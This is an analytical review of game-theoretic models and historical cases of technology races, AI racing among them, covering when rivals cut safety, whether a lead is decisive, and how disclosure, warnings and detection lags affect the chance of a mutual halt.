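In the cases discussed so far, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one when both sides can see the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that an uneven race can also be the more dangerous one. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and can see each other's level of knowledge. At the highest of three levels, a state can deploy the technology safely and is sure to succeed. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

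A laggard's decision depends on how bad losing would be and on whether its current technology could win. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. With an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.1 and deploying is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and deploying 0.65, so it waits. It would also wait at the higher enmity if its technology had only a 1 percent chance of winning, because deploying would then be worth 0.09.

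In this model, a laggard is therefore dangerous when it badly wants to win and has technology good enough to try. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so the risk to both states falls. With moderate enmity or a weak laggard, *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the usual result that a close race is more dangerous, because the laggard deploys only if it catches up.

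The two models differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues have both states choose once before their performances are compared, so close rivals undercut each other. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, either state can end the race by deploying successfully, even from behind, and both have a reason to wait because their technology will become safer. Stafford and colleagues point out that a race might instead end when the laggard gives up, in which case they would expect competitors to cut the most corners just before that point.

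Because states can wait, a small safety improvement can also raise the overall risk by tempting them to deploy sooner. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a state has some chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version. If that chance is above about 20 percent, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up, and then deploy only a weaker version. If researchers reduce it to just below 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions and cannot become less cautious.

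### Misjudging the gap

These calculations assume that both sides know the true gap, which Compton did not know in 1942. The effect of the leader misjudging the gap can be worked out from the certain-winner formula, under which the leader chooses a safety level of gap/η. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, enmity is 0.9, and the laggard knows both the truth and what the leader believes.

If the laggard's capability is 0.5 but the leader believes it is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.22 when it could have chosen 0.56 and still won. This overestimate raises the risk of disaster from 0.44 to 0.78. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise mention earlier work in which overestimating a rival leads to too much investment in capability and more risk.

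If the laggard's capability is 0.8 but the leader believes it is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.56, and the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.36. The risk is then 0.64, compared with 0.78 if the leader had known the laggard's true capability. Underestimating a close rival therefore makes this race less dangerous, but the leader loses. A government that cares mainly about winning would rather overestimate its rival, and overestimating raises the risk for everyone.

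The effects of a laggard's mistakes are harder to predict. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that overestimates the leader thinks it has little to gain by waiting, so it has a reason to gamble now. But it may give up if it also concludes that its own technology has no chance. Correcting an exaggerated view of the leader could therefore discourage one laggard from gambling and encourage another to stay in the race.

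### An experiment with visible rivals

None of these models shows whether people behave as the equations require. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 completed it, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

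A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. By comparison, a player typically earned 1 or 2 units in a round. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

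The experimenters, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found no difference. A separate test of each participant's appetite for risk also did not predict how often that person chose unsafe development. Participants chose it more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, although the experimenters added that group after seeing the first results.

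The strongest other pattern in the data was that participants responded to what their rival had just done. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. This suggests that one competitor's unsafe choice can prompt the other to make one too, even if neither especially likes risk.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe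 these findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal.

Participants could see their rival's last choice and results so far. Everyone had the same abilities, since safe steps were the same length for every player, as were unsafe steps. The experiment therefore cannot show what people do when they do not know how capable a rival is, or whether hiding that information would make them more careful. Its main finding depends on visibility, because players can't copy a choice they don't see. The experiment also provides no evidence about decisiveness, because whoever was ahead at the end always took the prize or lost it through their own setback.

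*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with advanced language models as players and reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do. Simulated races between language models may therefore be a poor substitute for experiments with people.

### Whether a lead in AI is decisive

People who call AI decisive may mean that a small lead now will determine who builds the most powerful systems, which is a claim about m. They may also mean that whoever builds those systems first will gain lasting power over everyone else. That would raise enmity, because losing the race would be worse. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

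The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and progress gets faster as their models improve. The second developer remains three months behind, but those three months contain more and more progress, so a lead that hardly matters today could become very large. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, accept that this could create a lasting advantage but doubt that it will. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down, and they argue that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Rivals might still catch up too late if the leader had already used its advantage.

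*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the leader would have such an opportunity. AI is likely to advance through a series of capability levels, so a leader would need to reach a level that gave it a decisive advantage even over a rival one level below. The rival might also attack the leader's data centers before the leader reached that level, or steal its model, since no developer can currently keep out a determined state.

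Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race has no finish line. The space race had a goal, landing on the moon, but military AI will go on improving, and a country that is ahead one year may be behind the next. They point out that what one developer learns soon reaches others. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

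Like Hiroshima, o1 showed competitors that an approach worked, so they could invest in it with less fear of wasting money. But DeepSeek could learn this only because OpenAI had released the model. A company that kept a similar breakthrough for internal use would reveal less to its rivals, so how fast released models spread may be a poor guide to how long a secret lead would last.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making the most advanced computer chips. These depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. But AI runs on advanced chips, so a country could keep its lead in computing power long after losing its lead in methods.

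Having the best model would not immediately make a country more powerful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from their adoption, and finds that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. If armed forces take years to make use of a new model, their rivals have years to respond. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) questions whether a state could even control the most advanced AI it built. If it could not, being first would put the state in danger without giving it the power it had raced to gain.

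Fast diffusion has two opposite effects on risk in the models. It lowers enmity by making victory less valuable, since the loser soon has the same technology. But it also keeps competitors' capabilities close, which is the most dangerous position under public information if the race is decisive. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly is therefore reassuring only if it convinces governments that coming second would be tolerable.

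Governments act on their beliefs about how decisive a small lead would be, whether or not those beliefs are right. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "speed wins", and they worry that such talk could create the race it describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest how this might happen. A state that does not think the race is decisive might still cut back on safety if it believes its rival thinks so, because it expects the rival to take more risks. Two governments could then race each other even if both privately doubted that a small lead would settle anything.

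## Why rivals reveal, hide or exaggerate their progress

The race models fix in advance what each competitor knows, but in practice competitors choose much of what their rivals find out. A company decides whether to publish a test result, and a government may display a new missile, hide it, or boast about missiles it has not built. Anyone who receives such information has to consider why the rival released it.

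### Why competitors cannot simply tell each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when an agreement would spare both sides the losses of war. In one of his examples, two states dispute how to divide $100, and they could fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each expects a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer an even split. If each is certain it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

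Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would make the same estimate of who would win a war. If their estimates differ, at least one state must know something the other doesn't, such as how well a secret weapon works. But each knows that the other has secrets, so each should doubt its own estimate, and both could avoid a war by sharing what they know. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain a war; something must also keep the states from sharing their information.

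Fearon argues that states can gain by misleading each other. Exaggerating its strength may help a state deter a challenge or win concessions. A state that hides its strength may keep an enemy from finding its weak points, or preserve the chance of a surprise attack.

These motives make plain statements almost worthless. If a state demanded less from any neighbor that called itself strong, every neighbor would call itself strong, so the state would learn nothing and might as well demand the same of all of them. A signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks large enough to deter a weaker state. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops and making public promises that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. He adds that such signals may even raise the risk of war, because some of the most convincing ones are dangerous. Similarly, a competitor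 in a technology race that hurries to stage a convincing demonstration may take the same risks as one that hurries to win.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that leaders have often proved their capabilities without sacrificing much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck compelled Russia to accept his terms by showing its ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. An AI company can also prove an existing capability without much sacrifice, by letting outsiders try its model on problems they choose.

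Competitors can prove strength much more easily than weakness or restraint, because a demonstration proves only that they have at least the capability shown. A company that wanted to convince its rivals that it was not far ahead could not do so by showing them a mediocre model, since it might also have a better one.

### Reasons to reveal and reasons to hide

A leader may want its rivals to see its lead, because a laggard that cannot catch up has less reason to take risks. This helps the leader when the lead is large but can hurt it when the lead is small. In the 2013 model, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1, a leader with a capability of 1.0 gets a payoff of 0.53 when capabilities are private. Making capabilities public raises the payoff to 0.78 if the laggard's capability is 0.3, but lowers it to 0.22 if the laggard's capability is 0.8, because close rivals who can see each other's capabilities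 cut their safety. A leader considering disclosure usually doesn't know how capable the laggard is.

Progress by one competitor can also show the others that a goal is achievable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, by the economist Haotian Ding, mentions work by Shao and colleagues in which a firm's milestone is evidence both that its lead has grown and that the goal is feasible. Firms in that work disclose a milestone when the news discourages their rivals more than it encourages them.

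Fear of attack gives states a reason to hide their progress, but also a reason to reveal it. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace holds if states can see all of each other's investments in arms, because the threat of a preventive war deters any attempt at a large shift in power. A state that can arm in secret may be tempted to finish a weapon before its adversary finds out. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Secrecy can therefore protect a state that is building a weapon, but it can also lead to an attack on a state that is not.

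Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, go further than Fearon by explaining where private information comes from. In their models, two states start with no secrets, invest in military strength and then bargain. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about how much it has bought, although this creates a risk of war. Suppose a rival is sure that a state has bought 100 missiles, and always offers it terms good enough to avoid war. The state could secretly buy only 50, save the money and still get the same terms. A rival that expected this would offer less, and the state would then have a reason to buy more than the rival expected. No predictable level of arms is stable, so both sides end up uncertain. Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

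Some weapons also work only while they are secret. If an army learns which flaw in its software an enemy plans to exploit, for example, it can repair the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these weapons clandestine capabilities. They compare them to the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but deters nobody because the Soviet government has kept it secret. A government with a clandestine capability faces a harder choice, since proving that the weapon exists to deter rivals may also make it useless.

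In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. In the 1960s, the United States kept its methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviet Union could easily make its submarines harder to find. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy later gave the methods away, and the Soviet Union responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping its submarines closer to home.

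By the 1980s the United States could again find some of these submarines, and was confident that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet ones, however much the Soviets knew. American admirals began to discuss their country's abilities much more openly, including before Congress. According to *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview with Long, a former official said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

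Long expects disclosure to be most useful in a prolonged peacetime rivalry like this one. In a major war, a state simply uses its secret weapons. In a crisis, it may reveal one and make its adversary back down, but the adversary can repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective while reportedly feeding it false technical information. As late as 1988, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) saw no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure may even lead rivals to spend money defending against something they do not fully understand.

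When AI companies publish a model's test scores but not its training methods, they show what it can do without revealing how they built it. Withholding the methods may protect a company's lead only briefly. For example, DeepSeek released a competing model soon after OpenAI released o1.

### The Soviet missile bluff

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. On February 5, 1959, Premier Nikita Khrushchev said his country had organized mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a June 1959 CIA paper accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

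In February 1960 American intelligence agencies issued the forecast shown below. The Air Force dissented and gave its own figures.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Joint forecast of Soviet missiles on launchers | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

By Fearon's reasoning, the analysts should have ignored Khrushchev's boasts. But they also had better evidence that supported the boasts, since the Soviet Union had tested missiles and was still testing them. Parkinson and Potter find that the forecast was wrong mainly because the analysts did not know the Soviet Union had decided to build only a few missiles of the first type. The continued tests led them to expect many more. Khrushchev was exaggerating a real achievement, and Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from seeing by how much.

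The analysts learned more from the number of Soviet missile tests, which the Soviet Union had not intended as a message. In November 1958 a panel of advisers expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it found that there had been only 15. It concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, whereas the intelligence agencies had earlier believed it was a crash program.

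Even so, the agencies could not agree on numbers. In February 1960 they had not identified any launch sites, so their forecasts depended partly on what they thought the Soviet Union wanted. The Air Force, which believed the Soviet Union was seeking decisive military superiority, made the highest forecasts for later years.

New intelligence, including photographs, largely ended the dispute in 1961. Estimates of Soviet strength in the middle of that year still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum of September 6 published by the State Department. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that by September 21 most agencies had settled on 10 to 25, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. The true number at midyear was 4, so even the corrected estimate was too high.

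The United States then revealed what it knew because it was far ahead and wanted the Soviet Union to know. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. On October 21, during a crisis over Berlin, he gave a speech about American strength that President John F. Kennedy had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. He said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that one purpose was to influence the Soviet Union in the dispute over access to Berlin.

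Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet bluff backfired. Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would give up the race and make concessions if it thought it was far behind, but the United States built missiles faster instead. Fear of being behind may have started this buildup, but it explains only part of it, because most of the missiles were added after the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles that year and more than 1,000 by 1965.

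### Sputnik and South Africa's bombs

Revealing real progress can prompt rivals to speed up, which is one reason competitors hide it. The Soviet Union proved its capability in October 1957 by launching its first satellite, Sputnik. The American government knew about the Soviet satellite program but had underestimated its progress, and President Dwight Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, he gave new priority to Vanguard, an American satellite project that had fallen behind schedule. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958.

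South Africa hid its progress for almost two decades and carried out no public tests. It began pursuing nuclear weapons in 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979, had made five more by 1990, and dismantled all six in 1990 and 1991. South Africa risked isolation or retaliation if others found out, because neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb.

The program was not completely secret. The United States became suspicious when South Africa refused to let inspectors into its reactors, and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that foreign governments did not realize how far the program had advanced. These governments responded moderately, and no rival started a program to catch up.

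### Whether four cases can support a theory

Emery-Xu and colleagues list these three cases and a fourth, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in a table that gives the risk a laggard takes when it faces a capable leader.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low (South Africa's nuclear program) | High (missile race) |
| Public | High (space race) | Low (Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

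The treaty represents a large gap that everyone can see. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but do not risk a race, and they attribute North Korea's decision to build them to its high enmity.

The overall pattern agrees with the model, but several cases do not fit their positions in the table. In the model, when capabilities are private, a small gap is safe only because a laggard close to a capable leader must also be capable. South Africa had six fission bombs, while the superpowers had thousands of weapons, many of them far more powerful. (Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call South Africa's bombs thermonuclear.) Under the model, a competitor so far behind should have been reckless.

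The table treats the United States as a laggard in the missile race, although the country only believed it was behind. Soviet deception contributed to that belief, but competitors in the model cannot deceive each other because they cannot send messages.

The cases are also not independent. The space race and the missile race involved the same two countries in the same years, and Sputnik was one reason Americans began to worry about Soviet missiles. Yet the table lists the space race as a close race with public information and the missile race as an uneven race with private information. Countries might comply with the treaty even if they were not far behind, because those that build a bomb in violation of it risk retaliation and those that comply gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

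The evidence from these cases is how many missiles a country built, how fast it launched a satellite, and whether other countries started weapons programs, none of which measures safety directly. There is only one case for each combination, so differences in enmity or technology could explain any contrast between the cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer them as illustrations, and a proper test would need many races, classified by people who did not know how the races turned out. Sputnik alone, however, is enough to refute the idea that showing a lead always discourages rivals.

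### Warnings that reveal progress

A laboratory may also reveal its progress without wanting to, by warning others about a danger it has found. In Ding's model, published in November 2026, a laboratory with proof of such a danger can publish it or stay silent. Publishing takes money and effort, for instance to check the findings and remove details that attackers could use, and the amount varies between laboratories. If the laboratory publishes, outside defenders can act on the warning, and a rival decides whether to start its next training run earlier.

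Suppose a laboratory warns a rival of a danger and proves it is real, without stating how advanced its own project is. The rival can still infer something about the laboratory's progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Proof of the danger makes the rival more reluctant to hurry, but learning that the laboratory may be ahead gives it a reason to catch up.

Suppose 70 percent of the laboratories with such proof are advanced (Ding calls this share q). The rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks the laboratory is more than 50 percent likely to be advanced (the threshold u). If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2, because it has a lead to lose, and any other laboratory loses 1. Publishing brings a benefit of 1.1, before subtracting its cost.

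If the rival accelerated after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by publishing and gain at most 1.1, so it would stay silent. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would be equally willing to publish, so 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would want to accelerate.

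In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to make half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent. The share of warnings followed by acceleration is the benefit of publishing divided by

2 + (1 − q) × u × (2 − 1)/(q − u) = 2.75.

With a benefit of 1.1, this share is 40 percent. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 0.8 through acceleration, so it publishes if its cost is below 0.3. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.4, so it publishes if its cost is below 0.7. If costs are evenly spread, an advanced laboratory is three sevenths as likely to publish as a less advanced one. But there are seven advanced laboratories for every three less advanced ones, so half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories.

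If a subsidy doubles the benefit to 2.2, the rival accelerates after 80 percent of warnings. The cost limits double to 0.6 and 1.4. Because the table assumes that costs are evenly spread between 0 and 5, both kinds of laboratory then publish twice as often, and the rival's belief stays at 50 percent. The last row of the table adds a confidential channel that lets a laboratory report to defenders without the rival finding out. A confidential report is worth 0.9 to the laboratory, slightly less than a public warning, because it reaches fewer defenders.

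| Benefit of publishing | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Public warnings followed by acceleration | Rival's belief after a public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6% | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 12% | 28% | 80% | 50% |
| 1.1, with a confidential channel | 18% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

A regulator that looked only at published warnings could easily miss the effect of the subsidy. There would be twice as many warnings, all true and from the same mix of laboratories as before. But rivals would accelerate four times as often, because each warning would also be twice as likely to prompt rivals to accelerate. The rival's belief stays exactly the same only if there is a single threshold for accelerating. Ding shows that if rivals differ in how costly acceleration is, the subsidy raises their belief somewhat, though less than it would if they did not accelerate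 more often in response.

If a law made laboratories publish every such finding, they would have no choice about reporting, so the rival would lose its reason for doubt. It would put the chance that a reporting laboratory was advanced at 70 percent and accelerate every time. Without such a law, if the benefit of publishing is no more than 1, every laboratory may stay silent because each expects that a warning would mark it as advanced.

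### When a warning still reduces the danger

A warning can lead a rival to speed up and still make an accident less likely. Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk if a laboratory's only benefit from publishing is a smaller chance of an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory bears the cost of publishing and may lose part of its lead, so it would publish only if it expected the defenders to reduce the risk by more than the rival's acceleration would add.

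This guarantee can fail if laboratories also receive money or publicity for warnings. In one of Ding's examples, the defenders' response lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. On average, each warning lowers the risk by 1.4 points if acceleration follows 40 percent of warnings, but raises it by 0.2 points if acceleration follows 80 percent, even though every warning is true and defenders act on it.

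Some reward may still be useful, because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so may warn too rarely. With these figures, the overall risk is lowest when acceleration follows 37.5 percent of warnings. The guarantee can also fail without any reward if the warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's acceleration endangers other people.

The confidential channel helps because it lets advanced laboratories warn defenders without alerting the rival. In the example, an advanced laboratory gives up 0.2 of the benefit by reporting confidentially but avoids a possible loss of 2. If the rival accelerated after more than 10 percent of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to the public warnings that remained. The share of public warnings followed by acceleration therefore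 falls to 10 percent. Each public warning then lowers the risk by 2.6 points instead of 1.4, and more laboratories of both kinds report.

About half of the advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly. The rival's belief after a public warning is therefore still 50 percent, as it was with the subsidy, though acceleration is now much rarer. Ding suggests that researchers studying how warnings affect a race should compare public warnings with complete evaluation records that an overseer keeps confidential.

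If confidential reporting is the only channel, never leaks and is hidden from the rival, the rival does not accelerate. An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments would not be hidden from the rival, because the government receiving the warning would be the rival. Even when confidential reporting does not cause the rival to accelerate, a public warning may still be safer if it reaches many more defenders.

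### The Mythos announcement

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026, that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. It left the details of unfixed flaws out of the announcement, where attackers could have read them, and shared them through coordinated disclosure. An intelligence agency with the same model might have kept the flaws secret, since a flaw is of little use to an attacker once it is fixed.

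Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right that Anthropic gained publicity from the warning, the guarantee that warnings lower the risk would not apply here, because it covers only unrewarded warnings. His remark does not show that OpenAI sped up its own work.

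Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a program, running since February, that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity capabilities. But giving defenders better tools is different from hurrying to build a more dangerous model. Finding out whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans would require comparing what it did after April 7 with its earlier schedule.

Even that comparison could not isolate the effect Ding describes. In the model, the rival has to infer progress from a warning about danger, but Anthropic published summaries of its AI system's test results alongside its warning. A competitor could have responded to the results rather than the warning.

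There is better evidence that companies respond to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumors concerned mathematics and came with no evidence of danger, so we cannot tell from this case whether such evidence would have made OpenAI hesitate.

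## Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A company considering a halt in development needs to know whether its rivals will halt too, and it cannot learn this from their test scores. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study this problem with two equally capable firms. Each advances its technology at the same speed until it chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does.

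While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced technology. It disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built. A firm that stops alone therefore gives up its chance of getting ahead without ending the danger. When the danger is small compared with the profits from progress, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, but when it is large, each would stop if the other did.

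### A race that both sides can watch

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond a certain level of technology, which they call the ceiling. If one firm stops at the ceiling and the other continues alone from there, the second firm's profits grow at the same rate at which it risks disaster. Beyond the ceiling, a firm would not continue even if its rival had just stopped at the same level.

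A firm that stops at the ceiling knows its rival will see this and, now racing alone, will also want to stop. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, without fear of being left behind. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops brings the race closer to having only one firm left.

In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize. The prize grows at rate β with a firm's own technology, and γ measures how strongly the shares depend on who is ahead. The rate of disaster starts at λ0 and grows at rate κ as the technology advances. If the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2. This equals the rate of disaster when the technology reaches

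ceiling = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ0).

Suppose β is 0.3, κ is 0.4 and λ0 is 0.2. If γ is 0, the firms split the prize equally whatever they do, so there is no rivalry, and the ceiling is 2.5 × ln(1.5), or about 1.0. If γ is 1, the ceiling rises to 2.5 × ln(4), or about 3.5.

If the firms can observe each other perfectly, this race ends, but the risk of a disaster before then is still high. The chance of a disaster before the firms reach the ceiling is 22 percent without rivalry and 78 percent with it. The firms might stop earlier, but in every equilibrium the race continues at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. With γ at 1, that point is about 1.9, and the chance of a disaster before the firms reach it is about 44 percent.

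### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag of random length, so a firm that learns its rival has stopped doesn't learn when. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, which is still advancing, and remains exposed to disaster.

Another of their examples shows how long a lag the firms can tolerate. A firm's profits grow at 50 percent a year from its own progress and shrink at 25 percent a year from its rival's. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Racing leads to disaster after one year on average, so the race has already passed its ceiling. Racing forever is worth 1.18 years of current profit to each firm, stopping together is worth 10, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74.

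Stopping first is worth more than 0.74 if the rival may eventually notice and stop too. In this example, stopping first is better than racing forever if the rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to follow. If the rival takes longer, endless racing is self-enforcing, because neither firm gains by stopping while the other races, and both continue until a disaster occurs. Other equilibria exist in which both firms stop, but nothing ensures that they reach one.

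Stopping first is justified with a lag of up to 15 years, even though disaster comes after one year on average. With a 15-year lag, news of the stop has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before the disaster. That small chance is enough because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing.

The limit is shorter for a less dangerous technology. It equals

(rate of disaster − growth from own progress + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × growth from own progress).

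If the rate of disaster were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the average lag would have to be under 7 years. If the rate stayed at 1 but the firms discounted profits at 50 percent a year, the limit would be 3 years. Competitors that doubt the danger or think mainly about the near future therefore need faster detection.

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would rather stop second. If news that a rival has stopped takes one month on average to arrive, stopping first is worth 9.1. If the rival has just stopped, racing on until the news arrives is worth 9.6, because the firm gains some ground in the meantime. The result is a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end but each hopes the other will stop first.

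Fast detection keeps this contest short. The advantage of stopping second is about 0.5, but another month of racing by both firms leaves each of them worse off by about 0.6, mostly because of the danger. A firm that held out for much longer than the lag would lose more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the average overshoot past the ceiling is about as long as the lag. Halving an already short lag should therefore roughly halve the overshoot.

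### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

In the calculations so far, each firm knows that the other would stop under the right conditions. Suppose instead that each thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A government might suspect this of a rival that publicly dismisses the danger.

Two firms that are willing to stop can do so together at a known time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. How sure a firm must be that its rival is willing depends on which approach they take. The table gives the minimum probability needed, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for the example above.

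| Average detection lag | To stop together | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52.3% | 5.2% |

Faster detection makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes it harder for both to stop at an agreed time, because a firm can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. Waiting for this proof means years of further danger if detection takes three years, but adds little danger if it takes one month, so with fast detection a firm stops on time only if it already trusts its rival.

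With a lag of two years, trust falls into three zones:

- Low trust, below 8.7 percent: the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Medium trust, from 8.7 to 17.4 percent: the firms may stop together, but they may also race forever, because neither would stop first.
- High trust, above 17.4 percent: stopping first is worthwhile, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing, the chance that they do is at most about 4 percent.

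When the lag is shorter than about 13 months, stopping first requires less trust than stopping together, and the medium zone disappears.

Faster detection can therefore make a race more likely before it makes one less likely. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that each see an 8.3 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If each firm would take three years to detect that its rival has stopped, the two can still stop together. If that lag falls below 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both race until disaster. Neither has a reason to stop first unless the lag is below about seven months. Even with a lag of one month, the chance that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 38 percent. If each firm saw less than a 4.7 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop, even instant detection would not help.

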